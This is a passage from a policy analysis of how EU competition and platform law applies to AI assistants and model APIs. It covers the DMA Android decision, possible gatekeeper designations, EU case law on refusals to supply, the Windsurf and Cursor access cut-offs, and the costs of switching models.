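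Kleidermacher and Liderman also say that Google must let users bypass certification and give any app powers such as screen automation. The Commission's guide doesn't mention this. If they are right, a scammer on the phone could talk a victim through the bypass. But the bypass would also be the only way for an app to get these features without approval from Google or a body Google had approved. Removing it would protect users from some frauds but give Google more power over its competitors.

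The two Google executives support their case with figures on fraud, including an estimate that people lost $442 billion to scams in one year. These figures show that criminals have good reason to target phones, but not how much fraud would increase if more assistants had access to Android's features. Twelve security specialists signed the post, several from companies that test or certify products. They know the subject, but some of their employers may benefit from more demand for certification.

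Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* says phone makers already vet assistants. ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, gives the example of Samsung in its *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* (2026). Samsung preloads Perplexity's assistant on phones, and the assistant responds to a wake phrase. So a phone maker can open such a feature to an outside assistant after checking it. But a startup without a Samsung contract can't get access that way, and Samsung can turn it down for purely commercial reasons.

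ITIF also warned that running several wake words at once would require a lot of work by phone makers and raise costs. The final text addresses some of these concerns by giving Google until August 2028, covering only phones that already have the necessary chip, and forbidding Google to pass the work on to manufacturers.

Apple also criticized the draft, telling the Commission that its only discernible goal was "open and unfettered access", as quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Defends Google Against EU Proposal to Give AI Rivals Access* (2026). The final text includes certification and emergency suspension, so it doesn't fit that description. Tech Policy Press' *Google and Apple’s Anti-DMA Lobbying Strategy Goes All-In on Security and Privacy* attributes Apple's intervention to fear of having to open its own system further. The Open Markets Institute, which supports tougher competition rules, called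 Google's security arguments overstated and asked for equivalent measures on the iPhone. Both companies clearly have an interest in keeping their systems closed, but prompt injection is a real problem regardless of their motives.

### Conflict with security law and user choice

Năsulea and Năsulea argue that the order conflicts with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products. They say the act requires a platform to give software only the access it needs, while the DMA requires Google to give rivals all the access Gemini has. They call the two "structurally irreconcilable".

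This seems too strong. An assistant that books taxis needs some way to use the taxi app, so giving it that access can satisfy both laws. The two laws would conflict if a rival could demand access that its product didn't need simply because Gemini had it. The certification terms could prevent that for the restricted features by tying each permission to a particular function. For ambient data, Google would have to rely on user consent and the integrity exception.

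Năsulea and Năsulea wrote on 9 April, before the draft came out, and the final text addresses some of their complaints. They objected that the Commission and Google were settling access between themselves while ignoring the user. Under the decision, users choose which assistants to install and must explicitly agree to each kind of access. They also proposed keeping ordinary access open to all and requiring security certification for deeper access. The decision does something similar, but it ties certification to terms written by Google, where they would have used the Cyber Resilience Act.

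Their worry about future agents is more convincing. The decision requires Google to share new functions as soon as its own services get them, so rivals' access will grow as Gemini becomes more capable. Permissions that are safe for an assistant that drafts emails might be dangerous for one that can also make payments. Changing the decision to address this would take a new proceeding, and Google may be able to respond faster by updating its certification terms. That would help if a new kind of attack appeared, but it would also let Google change the rules for its competitors.

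### Whether rivals need the access

Scott Morton supports the order by pointing to the history of Google's search engine. A US court found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, partly by paying Apple about 36% of search revenue to be the default search engine on Apple devices, which kept searches away from competitors. Scott Morton argues that Google could do the same with assistants by reserving Android's best features for Gemini, and that regulators should act now because acting later failed to repair the search market.

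The market for assistants doesn't look like the search market yet. Scott Morton acknowledges that competition is arguably stronger than it was when Google first signed its exclusive search deals. Kleidermacher and Liderman say tens of millions of people use ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity on Android every day. This shows that people will take the trouble to open a rival's app to ask a question, but it is little evidence of whether they would still use that app for errands if only Gemini could carry them out.

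Her argument for quick action also counts against parts of the final text. She was defending the draft, which would have given rivals most of the access in early 2027. The decision gives Google until August, and rivals must then pass certification to use some of the most valuable features. She also expects the order to encourage investment in European AI companies by guaranteeing them access to users. But investors won't see Google's final terms until May, and even then a startup won't know whether it will pass certification.

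Google could also comply by removing Gemini's special access in the EU. Daring Fireball's *The European Commission Ruled Months Ago That Google’s Integration of Gemini* (2026) points out that this would be the easiest way to achieve equal treatment, which is all the Commission can enforce. Apple has already chosen to keep its new version of Siri off European iPhones. Withdrawal would stop Google from using Android to favour Gemini, but people would lose existing features and rivals would gain none. In their August post, Kleidermacher and Liderman discussed how to carry out the measures and did not threaten to withdraw anything.

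### Google's appeal

Google announced on 29 September 2026 that it was appealing both July decisions, on Android and on search data. Sood (2026), in *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*, reported that the case would go to the General Court. Google's senior director for competition, Oliver Bethell, said the decisions would "weaken vital security protections on Android", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. He also warned of "irreversible harm", referring to the search data.

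ITIF makes a separate legal objection that some of the AI services in the proceeding are distinct from the Android operating system the Commission designated. This objection is weak for the wake-word chip and the home button, which are plainly features of the phone. It is more plausible for Gemini Nano, because a preinstalled model could count as a separate product. If the court agreed, rivals could lose guaranteed access to Gemini Nano but keep it for the other features.

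An appeal doesn't by itself suspend a Commission decision, so unless the court orders otherwise, Google will have to publish its draft certification terms by 1 February while it challenges the decision.

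## Whether existing law reaches AI model providers

The Android decision doesn't help a startup whose model supplier cuts it off. The startup would need a law that binds the supplier. The DMA doesn't cover any frontier model in its own right, though it can cover products that contain one. EU competition law gives some protection to customers of a dominant provider, and a 2025 judgment about an electric-car app strengthened that protection.

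### Why a model is not a core platform service

AI models are not among the ten kinds of service on the DMA's list, and a model API is hard to fit into the way the law measures platforms. The DMA covers services that stand between businesses and the people they want to reach, and it counts both groups. Apple's App Store, for example, connects developers with iPhone owners. Developers also use model APIs, but the people who use their products never deal with the model's provider. A law-firm employee who asks an application to tighten a clause is a user of that application, but it is far from clear that she is also an "end user" of the model.

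Cloud computing has the same problem even though it is on the DMA's list of core platform services. When the first designations were due in 2023, no major cloud provider notified the Commission, and each said it fell below the thresholds. According to the European Commission, respondents to the DMA review blamed the definitions of business user and end user.

EU regulators have not settled how far the DMA applies to AI. The *Joint paper by the members of the HLG on Artificial Intelligence*, from the DMA High-Level Group of EU digital regulators, notes that an AI component may be part of an existing core platform service or a distinct service, and asks for clarification of which AI services the DMA covers. The EU's AI Act regulates the safety and transparency of general-purpose models but gives competitors no right of access to them.

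### Models inside designated services

When a gatekeeper builds generative AI into a designated service, the DMA's duties apply to the whole service, including the AI feature. *Will the EU Designate AI Under the Digital Markets Act?* (Kirkwood, 2025) traces this reading to a Commission policy brief of September 2024. For example, Google Search now shows model-written summaries, called AI Overviews, among its results, and the Commission is monitoring whether they comply with the DMA.

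The Digital Markets Act's duties apply to the designated service, not to the AI model inside it. Google uses its Gemini models in Search and also sells access to them through an API. A startup that buys that access can't rely on the designation of Google Search, because the API is a different service.

This route also requires the company to already have a designated service. Ayşe Gizem Yaşar of the London School of Economics and her coauthors, whom Kirkwood quotes, point out that the DMA can't reach a "generative AI behemoth" that offers no core platform service. OpenAI and Anthropic would fall outside the law unless one of their own products fits a listed category of core platform service.

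### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets the following thresholds. It must have had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the most recent year. It must offer the service in at least three member states, and the service must have had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three financial years.

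On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a separate EU law on illegal content and other risks from online services. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT has 159.1 million search users in the EU. From January 2027 OpenAI must assess the risks its service creates, undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data, but none of these duties entitles a competitor to anything.

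The designation still makes a DMA case easier to imagine, since both laws define a search engine in nearly the same words. ChatGPT's search audience is about three and a half times the DMA threshold. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, far above the DMA's financial threshold. The DMA counts businesses whose websites are in a search engine's index as its business users, and any index that covers much of the web should exceed the threshold of 10,000.

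Under the three-year test, OpenAI would probably not meet the presumption until early 2028. It launched web search in ChatGPT at the end of October 2024. It reported about 41 million monthly EU search users for the six months to March 2025 and about 120 million for the next six months, so 2025 is probably the first financial year that counts. Some respondents to the review argued that three years is too slow for AI services and wanted a shorter period, but the European Commission decided to leave the thresholds unchanged.

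The Commission could act sooner, because after a market investigation it can designate a company that falls below the quantitative thresholds, as it did for Apple's iPad operating system in April 2024. It can also designate a company whose position is not yet entrenched but foreseeably will be, and apply only some of the duties. As of April 2026, it had never used this second power. The duties it could apply in such a case include data portability but not the sharing of search data, which a rival search engine would want most.

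OpenAI could also argue that its service is not an important gateway despite its size. Gatekeepers had made 15 such arguments by April 2026, and the Commission accepted seven outright. It agreed, for example, that Gmail and Outlook.com were not important gateways, because email uses open standards. OpenAI might argue that businesses can still reach the same customers through Google.

It is also uncertain what the designation would cover. People use ChatGPT to rewrite letters and debug code as well as to search the web, and the Commission calls it a "hybrid service". According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the DSA decision doesn't appear to separate these functions, and it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function in its own right.

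Even a broad designation of ChatGPT would do little for companies that build on OpenAI's models. If designated as a search engine, ChatGPT would have to share search data with rivals and treat the websites in its results fairly, but a startup that buys access to GPT models would gain no new right to keep that access.

### ChatGPT as a virtual assistant

The DMA defines a virtual assistant as software that responds to requests by giving access to other services or controlling connected devices. The definition dates from the time of Alexa and Siri, but it is a fairly good fit for a chatbot that can order groceries. It is harder to apply to a chatbot that only answers questions from its own training. The European Commission said in April 2026 that it was monitoring whether some AI services should count as virtual assistants.

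Classifying ChatGPT as a virtual assistant could open more access than classifying it as a search engine, because the duty behind the Android decision also applies to virtual assistants. If OpenAI let its own shopping service work smoothly inside ChatGPT, it would have to give outside shops an equally good connection for free. But to meet the numerical test, ChatGPT would need 10,000 businesses in the EU offering software or functions through it, which is harder than having 10,000 websites in an index.

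A competitor might go further and claim that the model itself is a "software feature" of the assistant, so OpenAI must share it too, but a court would probably want clearer words in the law before ordering that. The Commission did treat Gemini Nano as part of Android. But Gemini Nano runs on the customer's phone, so Google pays almost nothing when another app uses it. A large model runs in a data centre, and its provider pays for every request. Because the duty requires free access, OpenAI would have to pay to run its competitors' products.

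Both routes depend on how many consumers use a chatbot, so they would miss some of the companies that matter most to developers. Menlo Ventures estimated that customers spent more on access to Anthropic's models than to OpenAI's, but far fewer people use Anthropic's chatbot than use ChatGPT.

### The cloud investigations

The third route is through the cloud companies that host and resell models. On 18 November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether to designate Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers for AWS and Azure, although neither service met the thresholds. In June 2026 it reached the preliminary view that it should designate both. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cites lock-in, high switching costs and entrenched customer bases among the reasons. It adds that AI tools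 and partnerships have become "a decisive factor" when customers choose a cloud, and that AWS and Azure seem to capture much of the new demand.

Both companies objected. AWS argued that the EU's Data Act already regulates cloud services and that more rules could deter investment, according to Stan. Microsoft complained that the Commission was ignoring "the growing power of Google Cloud and Gemini", as Foo reported for Reuters. Microsoft has an interest in seeing a competitor regulated too, but its complaint has some substance, because Google, unlike Microsoft, has both a large cloud and a leading model of its own. Designating only AWS and Microsoft would leave Google's cloud free of these duties.

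By early December 2026 the Commission had not confirmed the gatekeeper designations it had planned for AWS and Azure in November. On 30 November, Dobler (2026), in *EU-Kommission will AWS und Azure als Gatekeeper zusätzliche Pflichten auferlegen*, still described the new duties as something Brussels wanted to impose. Once designated, the companies would have six months to comply. A breach can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide sales, or up to 20% if repeated.

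Because the Commission treats AI tools as part of what attracts customers to AWS and Azure, a designation could plausibly cover the services through which both companies resell models. If it did, AWS could not use the confidential data of an AI startup on its cloud to build a competing product. It would also have to give customers access to their data and could not make cancelling unreasonably hard.

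The DMA's main interoperability duty names only operating systems and virtual assistants, and its rule on fair terms of access names only app stores, search engines and social networks. Neither mentions cloud services, so AWS would not have to host a particular model or offer every customer the same price for one. The Commission has opened a third investigation into whether the DMA's duties suit cloud services. It covers interoperability between clouds, access to data, the bundling of services and one-sided contracts. The final report is due by May 2027 and may propose changes to the law.

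### Adding models to the list

The most direct solution would be a new category for generative AI, which representatives of France, Germany and the Netherlands have supported. The Commission would start with a market investigation under Article 19 of the DMA to examine whether the list should include new services, which can take 18 months. The Commission can update some duties itself, but it can't add a category, so it would then have to propose an amendment to the European Parliament and the member states.

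The original DMA took almost two years to get from proposal to law. At the same pace, an investigation that opened in early 2027 would lead to binding duties around 2031. The law's description of model providers would still have to make sense by then.

Lawmakers would also have to decide which duties to apply, because most of the existing ones assume a different kind of product.

| DMA duty | Nearest equivalent for models | Does the pairing work? |
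|---|---|---|
| Consent before combining personal data across services, Article 5(2) | Consent before training a model on data from another service | Partly. It comes too late for models the company has already trained |
| No forced sign-up to another core platform service, Article 5(8) | No forced chatbot account for people who want a different service | Not until the chatbot is itself a core platform service |
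| Free access to the features of operating systems and virtual assistants, Article 6(7) | The same model functions for outside applications as for the provider's own | Fails on price, because every request uses costly computing power |
| Data portability for users, Article 6(9) | Export of chat history and saved preferences | Yes |
| Data access for businesses, Article 6(10) | Export of a customer's requests, answers and usage records | Yes, but many customers already keep these records |
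| Search data for rival search engines, Article 6(11) | User conversations for rival developers | Doubtful, because conversations are even harder to anonymise than searches |
| Fair terms for businesses on app stores, search engines and social networks, Article 6(12) | Fair terms for customers of a model API | Yes, if lawmakers add models to the clause |
| Connections between messaging services, Article 7 | Connections between chatbots | Fails, because people don't choose a chatbot to reach its other users |

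The fair-terms duty is the closest match to what startups want, and it lets the provider charge for access. The interoperability duty has been the main one used to open up phones, but it would need a different price rule before it could apply to large models.

Alba Ribera Martínez, a visiting professor at the Brussels Study Center, thinks a new category would be a mistake. She argues, in Kirkwood's account, that most of the duties don't suit standalone AI services. A provider will already have combined the data and trained the model by the time the Commission designates it. She also warns that gatekeepers might outsource model development or withhold features from Europe. She would instead treat generative AI as part of existing services and designate more clouds and virtual assistants. That approach works well for regulating Google, but much less well for regulating a company whose main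 business is selling model access.

### Enforce, extend or wait

The Commission asked for views on AI as part of its review, and the European Commission sorted the answers into three camps.

Many respondents wanted the Commission to enforce the existing rules strictly. They thought the DMA could deal with most of the problems if the Commission opened operating systems to rival assistants, gave AI companies access to search data and designated the big cloud providers as gatekeepers. The Commission has largely followed this advice. It issued its two Google decisions three months after the review.

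Many respondents wanted to extend the law. Some asked for a new category covering models and chatbots, and others for a wider definition of search engines. The most far-reaching proposal would add model parameters to the data that gatekeepers must share. Gatekeepers would then have to hand over the product itself, which no current DMA duty requires. Publishers wanted clearer limits on how gatekeepers favour their own AI services.

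A smaller group, including gatekeepers and organisations close to them, urged the Commission to wait because competition was strong and the services were still new. They benefit from delay, but developers can choose between several leading providers, and open-weight models are not far behind. The argument is less convincing for distribution, where Google and Microsoft can put their own AI in front of people who already use their products.

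The Commission chose to enforce the current rules but has not ruled out an Article 19 investigation into AI services. It acknowledged that the DMA can't solve every competition problem in AI and said it would use competition law for conduct the DMA doesn't cover.

### When competition law requires access

EU competition law forbids a dominant company to abuse its position, whatever kind of service it sells, so it avoids the problem of categories. But someone has to prove dominance first. EU courts usually presume it at a market share of 50% and have found it at just under 40%. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic receives 40% of spending on model access, which would make a case possible but far from certain. Much would depend on whether the market included open-weight models and models that companies run only for themselves.

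Even a dominant company can normally choose its customers. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set out the main exception in its 1998 Bronner judgment. Oscar Bronner published an Austrian newspaper, *Der Standard*, with under 4% of daily circulation. His much larger competitor Mediaprint had the only nationwide system for delivering papers to homes early in the morning, and he wanted to pay to use it. The Court said that a refusal would be an abuse only if it met all of these conditions:

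- It was likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking for access.
- The dominant company had no objective justification for it.
- The service was indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute.

Bronner could not meet these conditions, because he could sell papers by post or in shops, even if those methods worked less well. He would also have had to show that a second delivery system would be uneconomic even for a newspaper as large as Mediaprint's, not just that his own was too small to pay for one.

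A startup that wanted a particular frontier model would almost certainly fail the indispensability test in *Bronner*, because it could buy a similar model from another developer or run an open-weight one. These might be worse for its purposes, but the Court of Justice treated postal delivery as an alternative to a rival's newspaper delivery network even though it might be less advantageous for some newspapers.

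### The Android Auto judgment

In February 2025 the Court of Justice relaxed the test for some platforms in a case about Android Auto, which lets drivers use phone apps on a car's screen. In 2018 the energy company Enel X asked Google to make JuicePass, its app for finding and booking charging points, work with Android Auto. Google refused, citing security and the work needed to create a template for that type of app. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €100 million in 2021.

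Drivers could still open JuicePass on their phones, so access to Android Auto was not indispensable, and Google would probably have won under Bronner. But the Court held that access need not be indispensable if a dominant company developed its platform intending to let third parties use it. Android Auto was never meant for Google alone, unlike Mediaprint's delivery system, which was built for its owner. Refusing access to such a platform can be an abuse if the refusal is capable of harming competition, even if access would only make the outside company's product more attractive.

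Google could still refuse if the connection would compromise the platform's integrity or security, or was technically impossible. If the only problem was that no template existed yet, Google had to create one within a reasonable time and could ask for an appropriate payment.

A model API seems to fit this description. OpenAI and Anthropic built theirs for other companies and advertise for customers. If a dominant provider refused access to a coding application because it competed with the provider's own, the developer would have a good argument that it need not prove the model indispensable. The developer would still have to show that the refusal could harm competition, which might be difficult if it could switch to a comparable model within a few days.

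The judgment is much less likely to help a customer who wants a model that the developer has kept for its own products. The developer could argue that Bronner still applies because it never built that model for others. The customer could reply that the platform is the whole API, and that the new model is just one more thing the API could offer. The Court did make Google create a new template, which supports the customer's argument. But a template connects an app to a platform that Google keeps running, while a frontier model is the expensive product itself. The developer's reading therefore seems more likely to win.

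A 1974 European Court of Justice ruling against Commercial Solvents may help model providers' existing customers. Commercial Solvents had supplied an Italian company, Zoja, with the raw material for a tuberculosis drug, but stopped when it decided to make the drug itself. A model provider that launched its own legal assistant and then cut off the legal startups on its API would be doing something similar. However, Commercial Solvents controlled the world's supply of the raw material, whereas a legal startup usually has other models to choose from.

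### The case for a strict test

Advocate General Jacobs, who advised the Court in Bronner, gave the main argument for making compulsory access rare. Sharing a facility increases competition in the short term. But if competitors can get access too easily, they have less reason to build their own, and a company that expects to have to share has less reason to invest.

Mandated access could discourage investment, which is a serious concern for frontier models because they cost a great deal to train and soon go out of date. A European developer might give up on training its own model if the law guaranteed it access to a good American one. The concern is greatest when a developer has kept a model for itself. It is much weaker when the provider already sells the model to thousands of customers at a price it chose, since serving one more on the same terms reduces its return only slightly.

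But the lighter test also creates a bad incentive. A company that opens an API may lose some of the freedom to refuse customers that Bronner protects, so a developer worried about lawsuits could keep that protection by selling only finished applications.

Competition law is also slow. Enel X asked for access in 2018, before ChatGPT existed, and the Court's judgment came more than six years after the request.

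### Rival assistants on WhatsApp

The first big test of how existing law applies to AI began in October 2025, when Meta changed the terms of the interface businesses use to reach customers on WhatsApp. From January 2026, the new terms barred companies whose main product was a general-purpose AI assistant. An airline could still answer customers with a chatbot, but OpenAI could not offer ChatGPT through the interface. Meta's own assistant stayed in the app. Meta said the interface was for customer service and that the chatbots were straining its systems.

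The DMA didn't clearly forbid Meta from excluding other companies' AI assistants from WhatsApp. Although WhatsApp is a designated service, the duty in Article 7 helps other messaging services, and an AI assistant isn't one. Competition authorities intervened instead. In December 2025, Italy's authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while it investigated. The European Commission opened its own case that month, and on 9 February 2026 it notified Meta of possible interim measures to reverse the exclusion. These are temporary orders for cases where waiting for a final decision could cause serious and irreparable harm. The case was still open when the Commission published its review in April.

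The dispute resembles Android Auto in that Meta had built the interface for other companies and then excluded some that competed with it. Italy's order came about two months after Meta announced the change, which shows that competition law can move faster than it did for Enel X. But an interim order lasts only until the authority decides the case, so a startup can't safely plan its business around one.

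### The narrower American rule

US law gives a rejected customer much less protection. A company with monopoly power may generally refuse to deal with competitors, and the Supreme Court has allowed few exceptions. In the best known, the 1985 Aspen Skiing decision, the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, then refused to sell it lift tickets even at full retail price. The Court concluded that the company was giving up profitable sales to hurt a competitor. In its 2004 Trinko decision, the Court described Aspen Skiing as "at or near the outer boundary" of antitrust liability.

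A federal appeals court applied these rules to software interfaces in 2013, when it rejected a claim against Microsoft by Novell, a former owner of the word processor WordPerfect. Microsoft had given outside developers details of certain Windows 95 functions before the launch and then withdrawn its support for them. Novell said that this delayed its product and helped Microsoft Word. Under the court's test, Novell had to show that Microsoft had ended a profitable arrangement and sacrificed short-term profits to harm competition. Microsoft had expected to earn more by favouring its own programs, which weighed against Novell's claim.

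A model provider that cut off a competing coding application could use the same defence, saying that its own application made better use of scarce computing power. Like the European rule, the US rule also discourages providers from selling to competitors at all, since a provider that has never done so has no earlier dealings for them to rely on. Proposals such as Ramzanali and Rajan's neutrality statute would fill this gap with a duty that doesn't depend on proving monopoly.

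### Switching under the Data Act

The EU's Data Act helps customers leave a provider, whereas the other laws might force the provider to keep serving them. Its switching rules have applied since September 2025 to "data processing services", which roughly means cloud services. The rules cover providers of every size, so nobody has to prove that a provider is dominant or wait for it to be designated.

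The EU Data Act doesn't mention model APIs, but they probably qualify as data processing services, which it defines as services that give customers on-demand network access to shared, scalable computing resources. A provider could argue that its customers are buying text, not computing resources, but the act also covers finished software used over the internet, and customers of that software don't think of themselves as renting computers either. The DMA High-Level Group lists the act's cloud rules among those that could make it easier to switch between AI services, but doesn't say whether they cover model APIs.

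If they do, a provider can't demand more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to switch. The move should normally take no more than 30 days, though the provider can extend this to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. From 12 January 2027, providers can't charge for the switch. Customers can take their inputs, outputs and related records with them, but not the provider's trade secrets, which would normally include a model's weights.

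These rights cover service contracts and data, which are a small part of the difficulty of switching for many API customers. The legal startup can already close its account and keep copies of its requests. Its harder problem is that the same instructions produce worse contracts when it sends them to a different model. The act requires a provider to help customers get comparable results after a switch only for basic infrastructure such as servers and storage. For other services, the provider must offer open interfaces and export the data in a common format, but the startup itself has to make the new model work.

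## Mandated access to model APIs

A law written for model APIs could do more for customers than the Data Act does, and it could take any of three forms.

An equal-treatment rule would leave the provider free to set its own prices and would mainly protect customers who want to stay with that provider. A common request format would let an application send the same request to any provider, which would help customers who want to switch. Regulated supply would make a provider sell to its rivals at a price that a regulator set or approved. It would matter most to a company that the provider would otherwise refuse or overcharge.

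### How Windsurf lost Claude

In spring 2025 Windsurf offered a leading AI coding agent, a program that writes and edits software at a user's request. The company had about $100 million a year in recurring revenue, according to Ramzanali and Rajan, and recommended Anthropic's Claude models to its users. In April OpenAI was negotiating to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, and in early May the press reported that the two had agreed.

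About four weeks later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it was withdrawing nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet Thinking. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which Windsurf wrote before Cognition bought it. Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay.

Windsurf could still get some Claude capacity through other companies that host the models, but not enough. It removed the three models from its free and trial plans, except for users who supplied a key from their own Anthropic account and paid Anthropic directly. The newer Claude Sonnet 4 was already available only that way. Windsurf also cut its rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to give users an alternative. Ramzanali and Rajan cite press reports that users were frustrated and that some left for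 competitors.

Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan gave two reasons for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and he cited a shortage of computing power. Competition may have been a third motive, because Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, competed with Windsurf. But Anthropic kept supplying Cursor, a larger competitor of Claude Code, so the reported OpenAI takeover seems a better explanation for why it singled out Windsurf.

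TechTalks' *Did Anthropic make a billion-dollar mistake by cutting off Windsurf from Claude?* (2025) notes that the decision had drawbacks for Anthropic too, since the company gave up an important sales channel and a large stream of interactions with programmers. In return, Anthropic avoided the risk that OpenAI would collect Claude's outputs and train its own models on them.

OpenAI never completed the purchase. In July, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal. Cognition, which makes a competing coding agent, bought the rest of the company. Two days after Cognition announced its purchase, all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. The timing fits Kaplan's explanation, though Anthropic had also been adding capacity.

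It is hard to tell how much the six weeks without full access harmed Windsurf. The sale to OpenAI failed partly because of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and Windsurf's product stayed on the market throughout. Still, Windsurf, a company worth billions, had a few days to replace its most important supplier.

### What the neutrality draft would have changed

Ramzanali and Rajan use Windsurf as their main example in arguing for a neutrality law. Their draft law would apply to companies of any size that offer a foundation model, their term for a general-purpose model. It includes a general conduct rule and five specific bans, and it requires companies to publish their prices and policies.

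| Provision in the draft | Likely effect in the Windsurf case |
|---|---|
| No unjust or unreasonable discrimination among similarly situated customers in price, access, speed, reliability or model versions | Anthropic would have had to justify refusing Windsurf while it served other coding tools, including its own |
| No bundling of model access with products the customer doesn't need for it | None, since nobody alleged a bundle |
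| No favouring of affiliated companies when computing power is scarce | Anthropic could not have taken capacity from Windsurf to give Claude Code or a partner more |
| No fees for switching models or using several at once | None, since Windsurf already offered several developers' models |
| No use of an application's confidential business information to compete with it | Claude Code's developers could not have used what Anthropic learned from supplying Windsurf. There is no evidence that they did |
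| No making access conditional on a practice the draft bans | None |
| Publication of prices and of policies on refusal and service quality | Windsurf might have known in advance that a sale to OpenAI could cost it Claude |

The conduct rule is the most important of these provisions. Ramzanali and Rajan say it would have prevented Anthropic from curtailing Windsurf's access. But the draft doesn't define "similarly situated", and Anthropic would have argued that a customer about to join OpenAI is in a different situation from other customers. If a court agreed, the rule would not have protected Windsurf, the example Ramzanali and Rajan use to justify it. Otherwise, Anthropic would have had to keep supplying a company that its main competitor was about to own.

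The ban on favouring affiliates when capacity is short might have been easier to enforce. A spokesperson for Anthropic said the company was prioritising capacity for "sustainable partnerships", and the draft's list of affiliates includes companies with which the provider has "a partnership". Anthropic could have replied that by "partnerships" it meant ordinary customers, but a regulator could still have checked who received the capacity that Windsurf lost.

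The draft has no minimum notice period. Much of the harm to Windsurf came from having only a few days to find other capacity. A rule requiring, say, three months' notice except in cases of misuse would have given Windsurf time to arrange it. Anthropic would still be free to choose its customers in the long run, so the rule would interfere much less with its business than a duty to supply Windsurf indefinitely.

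### OpenAI's dispute over Cursor

Providers have since cut off other companies. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) reports that Anthropic ended OpenAI's own access to Claude in August 2025, after OpenAI had used it to test GPT-5 before launch. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked Elon Musk's company xAI, which had been using Claude as a customer of Cursor, itself an Anthropic customer.

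SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. It also withheld its next model, Astra, from Cursor. OpenAI's contract allowed it to cancel after a change of ownership, and it gave the longest notice the contract provided for. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that Europe's switching rules gave Cursor no protection.

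IDC (2026), a market research firm, saw the cut-off as turning model access into "a competitive instrument". OpenAI sells its own coding agent, Codex, and the cut-off would have removed a leading alternative way of using its models. OpenAI let the November deadline pass without ending access, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that kept its models in the product, by then renamed Grok Build. According to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026), the agreement includes stronger protections around how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their outputs.

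So a provider that worries about a competitor doesn't always have to refuse it access entirely. An equal-treatment law could require the provider to offer access with restrictions of this kind before it cuts anyone off. Without such a law, whether a competitor gets that offer depends on its bargaining power. Most startups lack the huge product and well-known owner that SpaceX could bring to negotiations.

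A law would also need to say when a provider may refuse access because it distrusts a customer. When the Commission required Apple to open the iPhone to other companies, it did not accept distrust as a reason to exclude a company unless outsiders could verify the facts behind it. OpenAI says Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms, which outsiders could verify. But the admission concerned xAI's conduct, not Cursor's, and OpenAI had worked with Cursor for nearly four years.

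### What makes switching expensive

Suppose the contract-drafting startup wants to move to another model. It faces at least six kinds of work.

To switch models, an application maker first has to change the request format, which determines where the instructions, documents and settings go in each message to the model. Software can largely automate this programming. Windsurf offered more than 20 models from at least six developers, so an application maker can handle many formats at once.

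Prompts take longer to adapt. The startup may have spent a year finding the wording that stops one model from inventing legal citations or rewriting clauses it wasn't asked to change, and the next model fails in different ways. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as model-specific learning. An application maker gradually learns where a model fails and how best to adapt it, and some of that knowledge is no longer useful after a switch.

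Tool connections let the model search the firm's files or save a draft. A standard can describe a tool to every model in the same way, but one model may call it too often and another may fail to call it when needed. The startup therefore has to test everything again when it switches models, probably with lawyers reading sample contracts. A common format wouldn't make this testing less expensive.

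The remaining work concerns contracts and stored data. A customer may have committed to a minimum spend, and its own clients may insist on a new security review before their documents go to another company. The customer may also have files and records of past requests stored with the old provider, which the Data Act should help it retrieve.

Fideres, an economics consultancy, also counts workflows and staff training built around one provider's products as barriers to switching. It thinks these do more to keep customers with a provider than model quality does, because the best model rarely keeps its lead for long. But it also suggests that AI could reduce the problem by converting connectors and configurations from one system to another. Coding agents are already good at tasks like rewriting request formats, so the work that a common format would save is probably also the part of switching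 that is getting easier fastest.

### An illustrative switch

Suppose a firm spends €1 million a year on a model API, and an equally good rival is 20% cheaper. Switching would cost €150,000 and save €200,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in nine months. If a common request format cut the switching cost by €30,000, that would fall to 7.2 months.

That is a useful saving, but it changes the decision only if the firm expects the price difference to last between about seven and nine months. If the firm expects the difference to last for two years, it should move with or without the common format. If the old provider is likely to match the price within six months, the firm would save only €100,000 and should stay either way.

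Small customers are worse off because much of the work of moving is the same however little they spend. A firm that spent €100,000 a year and faced the same moving costs would need seven and a half years to recover them, or six with the common format. A small firm's product may be simpler to move, but the firm may also have only one engineer who understands it.

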